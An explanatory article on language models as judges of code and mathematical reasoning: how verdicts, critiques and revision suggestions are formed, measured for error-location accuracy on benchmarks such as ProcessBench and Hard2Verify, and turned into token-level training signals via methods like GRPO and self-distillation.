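# Language models as judges of code and reasoning: fine-grained critiques, general revision suggestions, and how far either can be trusted

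## What does a language model produce when it judges code or reasoning?

A language model is a computer program that reads and writes text in small units called tokens, each often a word, part of a word or a symbol. Developers use language models to write software and work through problems in mathematics, logic and science, and also to assess the results. A model that assesses an answer is called the judge, and the model that produced the answer is called the generator. The two are usually different models, though one model can do both jobs.

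A judge's output has up to three parts. The verdict is a label of correct or incorrect, a score, or a choice between two answers. The critique is a written explanation of what is wrong. The revision suggestion is advice on what to change, with or without the location of the fault. A judge whose main output is the critique is called a critic.

### Why anyone uses a judge

The obvious alternative to having a language model judge code is to run the code. A test feeds a program some input and compares the output with the expected one. But somebody has to design the tests and set up an environment in which the code runs, as He, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies of judges in software engineering. Many programming tasks come with too few tests or none, according to Tong and Zhang (2024) in *CodeJudge*. For a program that collects data from websites,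 writing a test can mean building stand-ins for the outside systems the program depends on.

Tests also miss errors. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real bug reports, each with the developers' own fix and tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a case from Django, a framework for building websites. The developers' test checks the output of `escape()` but never exercises `urlize()`, which the change also affects, so a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, another language model then tried to write a new test that the developers' fix would pass and the patch would fail. With those tests included, the pass rate fell to 58.2%. The procedure treats any difference from the developers' fix as a fault, so part of that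 drop may reflect behaviour that the bug report left open.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes the weakness to tests that never run the changed code and tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

Reasoning has no direct equivalent of running code. A program can compare a final answer with a known one, but Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that a model working on new questions has no answer key. A correct final answer also does not establish that the steps leading to it were sound.

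Human reviewers have too much code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out to double its pull requests, the proposed code changes that colleagues review before they are merged. The load on each reviewer doubled. Within months, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company. Of those who could compare, 56% found keeping up with reviews harder than before AI-written code, and 22% found it easier. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the pull requests with no trace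 of AI, but left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request.

A language model judge needs no test environment and does not tire, but its verdicts may be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that judges of code match human preferences on average, but that their decisions change with the model, the task format and the wording of the prompt.

### One judging call

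Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the generator answers:

```python
def numbers(n):
    return list(range(1, n))
```

Python's `range` stops just before its second argument, so for n = 5 this function returns 1, 2, 3 and 4. The right expression is `range(1, n + 1)`. Programmers call this familiar mistake an off-by-one error. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) included it among the 13 kinds of bug they planted in code to test automated reviewers.

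In *From Code to Courtroom*, He and colleagues write a judging call as a function, which comes to this:

judge(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

On the left, T is the type of evaluation (score one answer, compare two, rank several), C is the criteria, X is the answer or answers, and R is an optional reference, such as a solution known to work. On the right, Y is the result (the verdict), E is the explanation (the critique), and F is the feedback for improvement (the revision suggestion). E and F are optional. In practice, the model receives the inputs and the task itself as a single text prompt.

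The shortest prompt that Tong and Zhang tried gives the judge the problem and the code and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". Their fuller method uses two calls. The first tells the judge to list what the task requires, work through the code's logic and report any unmet requirement, without correcting the code. The second gives the judge only this analysis and asks for a yes or no. A short script then searches the reply for either word and records 1 or 0.

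Another of their prompts gives the judge a catalogue of faults, each with a severity, and asks it to list the ones it finds. The score starts at 100 and loses 5 points for a small fault, 50 for a major one and 100 for a fatal one, but cannot fall below zero. The score therefore depends on how the judge labels a fault as well as on whether it finds it. For example, the function scores 50 if the judge labels the missing n a "logic error", but 95 if it chooses "edge case not handled".

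A model can also give a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation and an improved version in one call. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a prompt for judging software requirements that asks for all three.

The order of the output matters. Lu and colleagues have their judges reason first and give the verdict last. Tong and Zhang give examples of what can go wrong otherwise, using the 2023 model GPT-3.5. In one, the judge first declared a correct function incomplete, then claimed that the code ignored how often each number occurs, although the code does count this. In another, the judge received an empty function, wrote a complete version, and assessed that instead. A fluent critique is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is based on a correct reading of the code.

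A reference solution can help, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. But a correct answer may look very different from the reference. The expression `[i + 1 for i in range(n)]` also yields 1 to n, and a judge that gives too much weight to surface differences could mark it down. Tong and Zhang suspected this was why reference solutions worsened their judges' agreement with human ratings on one dataset.

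### Scoring one answer and comparing two

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives sample prompts for both formats. In one, the judge reasons step by step about a single response and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. In the other, the judge reads two responses and answers A, B or a tie. Some judges write no text. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes models with an added output layer that returns only a number.

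A comparison between two answers doesn't establish whether either is correct. Neither `range(1, n)` nor `range(n)`, which gives 0 to 4 for n = 5, meets the task, but a judge could reasonably prefer the first. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing an answer that passes the tests with one that fails, and they allow no ties. They also show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, because the order alone can change the verdict.

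### The place of the feedback and its content

People often speak of "fine-grained" feedback as if it were one property. It combines two. One is granularity, the size of the piece of the answer to which the feedback attaches: a token, a span of a few tokens, a line, a step in an argument, or the whole answer. The other is content, which may be a bare mark, a diagnosis or a proposed change. The example function can receive any of these:

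| Form | Feedback on the function | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Token mark | `n` inside `range(1, n)`: wrong | One token |
| Line comment | "Line 2 returns the wrong numbers." | One line |
| Diagnosis | "`range` stops before its second argument, so n is missing." | No place given, though easy to infer |
| Concrete suggestion | "Replace `range(1, n)` with `range(1, n + 1)`." | A span |
| General suggestion | "Check the boundary cases and try some small inputs." | The whole answer |

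Several systems store the location of a problem and their comments on it in separate fields. In Kumar and colleagues' format, each finding has a file and line range, and separate fields for type, severity, description and an optional code change. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a system for improving research proposals, takes a similar approach. Its judge scores each checklist item 0 or 1, and for every 0 it returns the offending span, a description of the issue and a corrective edit. According to *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026), research on code review also treats finding the faulty line and writing the comment as different tasks with different measures.

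Feedback on the same part of a solution can still differ in content. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models on written feedback, compares three messages about a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The first says only that the solution is incorrect, the second adds the right answer, and the third goes through the solution step by step. Education research had similar categories earlier. Narciss's 2008 taxonomy separates knowledge of the result and knowledge of the correct response from more elaborate kinds of feedback. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) adapts this taxonomy.

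Both critiques and suggestions can be precise or vague. "For n = 5 the output lacks 5" is a precise critique that proposes no change, while "the bounds look off" is a vague one. A precise comment can still be wrong. The suggestion "Replace `range(1, n)` with `range(0, n)`" specifies an exact span and an exact edit, but following it would not fix the function.

Marking the faulty token is difficult when the error is a missing token. The function lacks `+ 1`, so the judge has to mark a neighbouring token, here the `n`, and that choice assumes a particular repair. Someone who would rather keep the range and add the last number afterwards might place the fault elsewhere.

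### Four uses of a judgement

The simplest use of a judge is to pick among answers, which takes only a verdict. The generator produces several candidates, and the judge chooses or ranks them. Lu and colleagues tested a version in which the generator made up to ten attempts, stopping when the judge accepted an answer. If the judge accepted none, they kept the last one.

A judgement can also guide a revision. The generator receives the critique or suggestion along with its first attempt, then writes a second. A verdict of "incorrect" alone gives it little guidance. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written feedback for language models, gives a typical message: "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4". The message locates the error and suggests a change, but doesn't explain why the step is wrong.

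Such a message changes one answer but not the model. The third use is training, in which judgements are used to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affect all its later answers. The same judgement can be used both to revise an answer and to train the model. *EvoIdeator* puts the written feedback into the prompt for the next draft and adds up the 0s and 1s to get a reward for training. Some methods assign rewards to smaller parts of an answer, such as the spans that a critique praises or faults in *Text2Grad* (2025).

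Finally, a judgement can help a human reviewer. Newman and colleagues asked developers how they used AI in review. Of those asked, 79% used it to understand a pull request and guide their reading, 46% had it write comments and posted a selection, and 23% let it post comments unedited. When AI had commented on code they were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Checking takes time, which may be one reason why developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up. Still, 78% of respondents thought it had improved the quality of their reviews.

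### Counting a judge's errors

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can go wrong in two ways, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Take 100 answers of known quality, with invented counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

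Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, so it falls when the judge reports a fault that does not exist, called a hallucinated fault. Recall is the share of real faults that the judge reports, so it falls when the judge overlooks one. If each rejection counts as one reported fault, precision here is 30 of 36, or 83%, and recall is 30 of 40, or 75%. When a critic lists several faults in one program, each fault is counted separately.

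Kumar and colleagues use "positive" to mean a real fault, while Lu and colleagues use it to mean a correct answer. Lu and colleagues' precision is therefore the share of accepted answers that are correct, which in the table is 54 of 64, or 84%. With enough attempts, resampling until the judge accepts an answer also ends in a correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the generator alone.

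*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) follows the same convention. It defines the true positive rate as the share of correct definitions that a model labels true, and the true negative rate as the share of falsified definitions that it labels false. Under this convention the translation is short:

- false rejection rate = 1 − true positive rate
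- false acceptance rate = 1 − true negative rate

*VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents, so the checkers were ordinary code, not language model judges. Their true positive rates ran from 21.1% to 70.2%, which means they falsely rejected between 29.8% and 78.9% of valid solutions. Their true negative rates ran from 79.2% to 96.3%, which means they falsely accepted between 3.7% and 20.8% of invalid ones.

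All these figures also depend on how researchers decide what is right. To match a reported fault with a known one, Kumar and colleagues first compare the file, the lines (with a tolerance of five) and the type of fault, and send only unclear cases to another judge. A comment on the example function that called line 2 a bug because "the range should start at 0" would pass that first comparison, though its diagnosis is false. Verdicts on whole programs are often checked against a set of tests, as in Jiang and colleagues' work, so gaps in the tests cause errors in the measurement. When the tests accept a faulty patch, as in the Django case, a judge's correct rejection is counted as a false one.

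## Can a model find the exact place where code or reasoning goes wrong?

Current models can often find the faulty step in a mathematical solution, but they are much less reliable at finding the faulty line or token in a program. This is partly because faulty tokens are rare, so even if a model wrongly flags only a small share of the sound tokens, the false flags can far outnumber the correct ones.

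Suppose a judge checks programs of 200 tokens, each with one faulty token. It catches the faulty token 90% of the time and wrongly marks 1% of the sound ones. On average it makes 0.9 true marks per program and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false ones. Its precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1.99), or about 31%, so most of its marks are on sound code. At the same two rates, a judge of 200 whole answers, half of them faulty, would on average reject 90 faulty answers and one sound one, for a precision of 90/91, or about 99%.

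In general, let r be the recall, f the share of sound pieces that the judge wrongly marks, and p the share of pieces that are faulty. Then:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

| Piece | Share that is faulty | Precision with r = 90%, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 in 200 | 31% |
| Line | 1 in 20 | 83% |
| Whole answer | 1 in 2 | 99% |

This is only an illustration, since real judges have different rates at different levels, but it shows how hard it is to mark tokens precisely. To reach 90% precision on tokens with the same recall, the judge could wrongly mark only about one correct token in 2,000.

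### Faults with no place of their own

The calculation assumes that the fault is a token in the program, but a fault can also be missing code. In the earlier example, `range(1, n)` lacks `+ 1`, and the fix leaves every existing token in place. Training or testing a judge on such faults requires a rule for where to put the label.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, took programs that failed their tests, had stronger models repair them with as few changes as possible, and labelled the tokens that the repair changed as faulty. They also label a token as faulty if the repair inserts something directly before it. For example, if the repair changes `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)`, the closing bracket is labelled faulty. This rule is reasonable, but a judge that marked the `n` instead would be scored as wrong even if it understood the bug.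 Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, also labels tokens and lines by comparing incorrect programs with repaired versions.

Such labels depend on the repair, since equally good repairs can put the same fault in different places. Many repairs are also large. Gros and Devanbu had models repair programs written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and these repairs touched 39% of the tokens on average. When no model found a repair, they used a reference solution instead, which touched 65% on average, though those may also have been the harder cases. The model-written repairs touched 16% of the tokens on HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, and 46% on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. If nearly half of a program has to change, it makes little sense to ask exactly where the fault is.

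Reasoning can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof in which Claude Sonnet 4 splits a problem into cases and ignores one of them. The judge, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step, but human experts rejected it. To catch such an error, a judge has to work out which cases the step should cover and notice that one is missing, not just check each sentence for falsehoods. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) gives some idea of how common omissions are. It classified 391 errors that AI agents made in customer service, programming and web research, and 33 of them (8.4%) were omissions.

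It can also be unclear whether the steps after a first mistake are wrong. Suppose a solution calculates x = 2 where x should be 3, and then does correct algebra with the 2. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this example in *ProcessBench* to show that people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are wrong, so they label only the earliest error. Pandit and colleagues are stricter and count every step that depends on a mistake as incorrect. The choice matters because dependent errors are common. In *From Anomalies to Failures*, 39.6% of the errors had spread from earlier ones, and only 33.2% were root errors.

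### Finding the first faulty step

Early evidence was discouraging. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. In one solution, the model drops the word "hypochlorite" from a list it is sorting and puts it back in the next step, so the final answer is right despite the error. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases.

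GPT-4 reached that figure when the researchers asked it about each step separately. It scored 39.8% when they asked a single question about the whole solution. But separate questions also led models to report mistakes more often in solutions that had none, and Tyen and colleagues suspected that each extra check added a chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly faults 5% of sound steps, and these errors are independent, it will fault about 40% of sound ten-step solutions.

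The second half of their experiment tested whether a model could correct a mistake without having to find it. The researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first mistake in its own solution, but no explanation of what was wrong. The model discarded that step, sampled a different one and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. With the true location, at most 11% of the right answers on any puzzle became wrong. So these models could use the location of a mistake even though they could not reliably find it themselves. How much a location helps with repairing real code is a separate question.

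ProcessBench uses harder material. Zheng and colleagues gathered 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest error in each solution. At least three experts had to agree, and the researchers dropped the solution if five experts could not reach that majority. They dropped about 30% of solutions, probably including many where the location of the error was most debatable.

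The main score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that passes everything scores zero. GPT-4o scored 61.9 on average, and o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9. Process reward models, which score each step but write no critique, did worse, with the best scoring 56.5. The labels also showed that a correct final answer can be weak evidence that the steps are right. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on the school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set.

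For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected solutions to recent olympiad problems from three of the strongest models of 2025. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, and rejected 780. The researchers then tested 29 judges on three tasks: grade every step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, and name the first faulty step. The scores below use the same kind of harmonic mean as ProcessBench.

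| Judge | Every step | Whole solution | First faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Every judge in the table scored lower on identifying the first faulty step than on judging the whole solution, by 20 points for GPT-5 and 33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weak judges accepted almost every step, so their false acceptance rate approached 100%. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench, which shows that results on easier solutions by weaker models carry over poorly to harder ones.

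Scores also depended on how the models were asked. When GPT-5 graded every step and the researchers took the first rejected one as its answer, its score for locating the error rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but the same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning before the verdict raised gpt-oss-120B's score for grading individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over many quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B did not help.

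Judges have improved since. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, tested GPT-5.4 on two sets of proofs. It had to identify the exact first faulty step or say that the proof was correct. Judging directly, it was right on 72.3% of 350 olympiad problems and 75.0% of 200 university problems. Their system breaks a proof into smaller inferences, picks out suspicious ones and translates them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation may differ slightly in meaning from the original, so the system scores its faithfulness before using the result. Accuracy rose to 81.4% and 84.5%. The system also checks whether a list of cases covers every possibility, and Seed-OSS-36B overlooked an omission of this kind.

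Errors are easier to locate with a reference solution, at least for the strongest models. The 2025 paper *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek* gave earlier models the reference solution, asked them to locate errors in students' work, and reported a negative result. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the reference solutions for 200 items from the two easier parts of ProcessBench. The model identified the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and came within one step in 94. It accepted 97 of the 100 correct solutions.

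Those two accuracies have a harmonic mean of about 91. In 2024, o1-mini scored 93.2 and 88.9 on the same two parts without reference solutions. The sample is small, but the lack of progress may be due more to the labels than to the judges. The first three experts all agreed on the location of the error in only 67% and 59% of the faulty solutions in these two parts, so a judge that is one step off may have chosen the same step as an outvoted expert.

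An error may also become visible only some steps after it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* describes a checking method that separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it began. Its 2026 experiments used four underlying models on the school problems from ProcessBench. The weakest model at this task was 45.9% accurate on faulty solutions when it judged each solution as a whole, and 68.1% accurate with the new method. The strongest model's accuracy stayed at 80.7%, but the share of sound solutions it wrongly faulted fell from 20.7% to 4.7%.

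The kind of error also affects how easily models can diagnose it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used proofs in which each step rewrites an expression according to a cited equation. Models diagnosed a step more easily when it cited the wrong equation than when it cited the right equation but wrote down the wrong result. A wrong result is harder to diagnose because the judge has to carry out the step itself and compare, rather than just see that the equation does not apply. Models that write proofs well do not necessarily check them well. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, when checking proofs, misses kinds of error that it rarely makes when writing them.

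A critic can locate an error correctly and still misunderstand it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly blamed step 2 of a solution to a handshake problem, but then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore counted a location as right only if the critic's correction also led to a valid solution. Most of the figures above come from tests without that requirement, so they may overstate how often a judge understands the error it points to.

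The results so far concern judges reading a finished solution. Theron's main experiment tested whether models notice an error while they are making it. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, small by current standards, stated their confidence after every step. At the first faulty step, their average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. Yet when Theron replaced the stated confidence at that step with 10%, the models recovered 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when it was replaced with 95%. Tyen and colleagues found the same gap between finding errors and correcting them. However, expressing the same doubt about a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

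### Finding the faulty line or token in code

Code rarely comes with numbered steps, and a bug may be a single character. *Semantic vs. Structural Signals* (Fedrushkov, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to assess code without running it, using HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems in several languages. In the first, a judge scored the solution's quality. In the second, the researchers measured the probability a language model assigned to the code, given the task, without instructing the model to judge it.

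Judges asked for a score did well on model-generated code, especially the larger judges, but failed to distinguish correct solutions from minimally altered copies. Scoring by token probabilities worked less well on generated code but consistently distinguished the original from its altered copy.

The way probabilities add up suggests a reason. A model assigns every token a probability in light of the tokens before it, and the logarithm of a program's probability is the sum over its tokens:

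log P(code | task) = Σ log P(token | task, earlier tokens)

If two programs differ in one token, the log-probability terms before that token are identical and cancel out, leaving only the altered token and its effect on the tokens after it. If the two programs were written independently, nothing cancels, and the sum also reflects length, naming and style. Another possible explanation is that the models saw the published solutions during training, which would make the originals more probable whether or not they were correct.

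Neither method is enough to locate a bug. A judge that cannot distinguish `range(1, n)` from `range(1, n + 1)` cannot reliably mark where they differ. The probabilities separate the two only when both versions are available, and someone who has the correct version doesn't need to search for the bug.

Security code poses a similar problem, because a patch often changes very little. *AutoTrace* (2026) showed seven frontier models code that was either vulnerable or patched, and told them which type of weakness to look for and which variable mattered. The best model scored 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did so largely by answering "vulnerable" by default. The labels come from AutoTrace's own checker, so some apparent mistakes may be labeling errors.

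Gros and Devanbu tested the more practical case, where a method has only one program and must estimate which parts need to change. The table gives the probability that a method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct line than to a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 |
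| Comparison with other samples from the same model | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Asking a model to rate each line | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Probe | 0.78 | 0.83 |

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Gros and Devanbu trained theirs on the labelled repairs. Raw token probability was barely better than guessing, which fits the HumanEval-X result. A low probability by itself may only mean that the programmer had many acceptable choices, such as what to name a new variable. The probes did best, but they worked less well on code unlike their training data. When they were trained on programming exercises and tested on functions from real GitHub projects, their scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.66.

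Klassert's results with probes show how much it helps to know beforehand that a program is wrong. The probes' best score for separating correct from incorrect programs on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 on the same scale. Finding faulty lines in a mixture of correct and incorrect programs was much harder. But when Klassert supplied only incorrect programs and had the probe rank their lines, the point of failure was among the top three in 81% of cases. Leaving out the correct programs raises p in the formula and removes every false mark the probe would have made in them. Ranking also removes the need to set a threshold for marking a line. Klassert therefore suggests screening whole programs first and looking for the faulty line only in those that seem wrong.

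Because few tokens are decisive, it is also hard to score a whole program by averaging the uncertainty of its tokens. In a 200-token program, each token counts for half a percent of the average, so one very uncertain token hardly changes it. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) proposes averaging only the few most uncertain tokens.

### Marks for human readers

Programmers can tolerate some false marks if checking them is quick. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers, who each corrected three flawed programs written by OpenAI's Codex, an early code model. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. To estimate the likely edits, the researchers watched other programmers fix the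 same programs and highlighted a token if at least four of six had changed it. They kept the total length of the two kinds of highlights nearly equal across the three tasks, at 203 and 205 characters.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

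Participants finished significantly faster with likely-edit marks than with low-probability marks. The advantage over no marks was less certain, and the differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Low-probability marks had no measurable benefit over no marks. They often fell on correct code, such as the start of a function or a new variable name, and one participant described them as noise.

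The highlights also changed what people edited. Participants left 35% of the tokens highlighted by the likely-edit version unchanged when they could see the highlights, compared with 54% of the same tokens when they could not. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 74% and 77%. So the programmers responded to highlights on code that plausibly needed changing, rather than editing whatever was highlighted.

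The likely-edit marks came from people who had already repaired those exact programs, an advantage no deployed tool would have. The experiment therefore shows what good marks could do, but not whether a model can produce them for new code. Even with these marks, one participant did not know whether to delete the highlighted part or add something to it, so the problem of omission also affects people reading the marks.

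Good highlights may also encourage people to stop too early. In one task, deleting the single highlighted "0" made the program pass every test provided but left an edge case wrong. Three of the nine participants who saw that highlight made this mistake, about the same share as in the other two groups. But they submitted their code sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with low-probability highlights. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence of over-reliance.

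Later tools show more than a coloured token. *HiLDe* (2025) highlights places where the model had significant alternatives and lets the programmer see and choose them, which gives at least some idea of what to change. In early trials, too much highlighting overwhelmed people. *TokenScope* (2026) links the uncertainty of individual tokens to the grammatical structure of the code, so a reader can inspect a whole expression or statement.

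## How is a written critique turned into a training signal for each token?

The most direct method compares the probability the model assigns to each token of an answer when given only the question with the probability it assigns when the critique is added to the prompt. Training then shifts each token's probability in the same direction the critique did. This method has clearly beaten ordinary training on programming problems, where the feedback came from running the code. In mathematics, with critiques written by another model, it has done about as well as training without critiques and worse than methods that learn from whole revised answers.

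### One reward for the whole answer

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, has the model answer the same question several times. The advantage of an answer is the number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the probabilities of its tokens. In the simplest form of GRPO:

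advantage of an answer = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and two are right. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting this average gives every token in a right answer an advantage of +0.75 and every token in a wrong one −0.25. If one of the wrong answers is `list(range(1, n))`, the correct tokens `list` and `range` get the same −0.25 as the closing bracket after `n`, where the answer went wrong. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch of granularity, because training updates single tokens but the reward describes the whole answer.

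Equal credit is correct on average. If all eight answers start with `return list(range(1, n`, the changes to those tokens cancel out, because 2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25, and only the tokens after that point get a net update. But long programs rarely share wording like this, so it takes many samples to separate the decisive tokens from the rest. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

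An earlier remedy, from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu et al., 2023), was to reward parts of an answer. People marked the spans that contained particular kinds of error, and Wu and colleagues used the marks to train models that reward each part of a new text. *Text2Grad* takes its positive and negative span rewards from written critiques instead.

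Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, object that this reduces the text to the same kind of numbers as ordinary reinforcement learning uses. The critique "`range` stops before its second argument, so n is missing" would become a negative number on a few tokens, and the information about what to write there would be lost. Span rewards are also hard to assign when the fault is missing code, because the missing code has no span to mark.

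### Scoring the answer again with the feedback in the prompt

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, published a method in January 2026 that does not require anyone to name a span. They call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer to a question.
2. The answer receives written feedback, such as an error message or a critique.
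3. The same model receives the question again, now with the feedback, and with a correct solution if another of its attempts succeeded. It does not write a new answer. The training program computes how probable each token of the original answer is under this longer prompt.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

Distillation means training one model to imitate the probabilities of another. Here the model imitates itself, so Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback the self-teacher and the model without it the student. The third step is fast because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, while it has to generate new text one token at a time.

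The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, adds up the difference between student and self-teacher at every position t of the answer:

loss = Σₜ KL( P(· | question, answer so far) ‖ P(· | question, feedback, answer so far) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability and q is the self-teacher's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed because otherwise the model could also reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

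Reducing this loss amounts to reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each possible next token v at each position:

advantage of v = log [ P(v | question, feedback, answer so far) / P(v | question, answer so far) ]

Suppose the model answered `list(range(1, n))` and the feedback is "For n = 5, expected 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 but got 1, 2, 3, 4". Up to `range(1, n` the feedback should change little. The table gives invented probabilities for what comes next:

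| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 0.90 | 0.15 | −1.79 |
| `+` | 0.08 | 0.80 | +2.30 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0.05 | +0.92 |

The divergence at this position is 0.90 × 1.79 − 0.08 × 2.30 − 0.02 × 0.92, or about 1.41. Positions where the feedback changes nothing add zero to the loss, so training concentrates on the place where the answer went wrong, even though the feedback mentions no line or token.

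The plus sign never appeared in the answer, but SDPO can still raise its probability while lowering the bracket's. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues compute this only for the student's most probable tokens, typically 100 per position, and group the rest together.

They show a real case of the opposite mistake, in which Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote `range(1, n + 1)` and got the feedback "Don't include n." The tokens where the range had to change got negative advantages, and most other tokens got advantages close to zero.

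The self-teacher has to change slowly. When it always had the student's current weights, the best accuracy on a set of programming problems was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A self-teacher frozen at its starting weights reached 48.8%, and one whose weights moved gradually toward the student's reached 49.3% or 50.6%, depending on the method.

### Learning from program output

The programming problems came from LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest-style questions published between February and May 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

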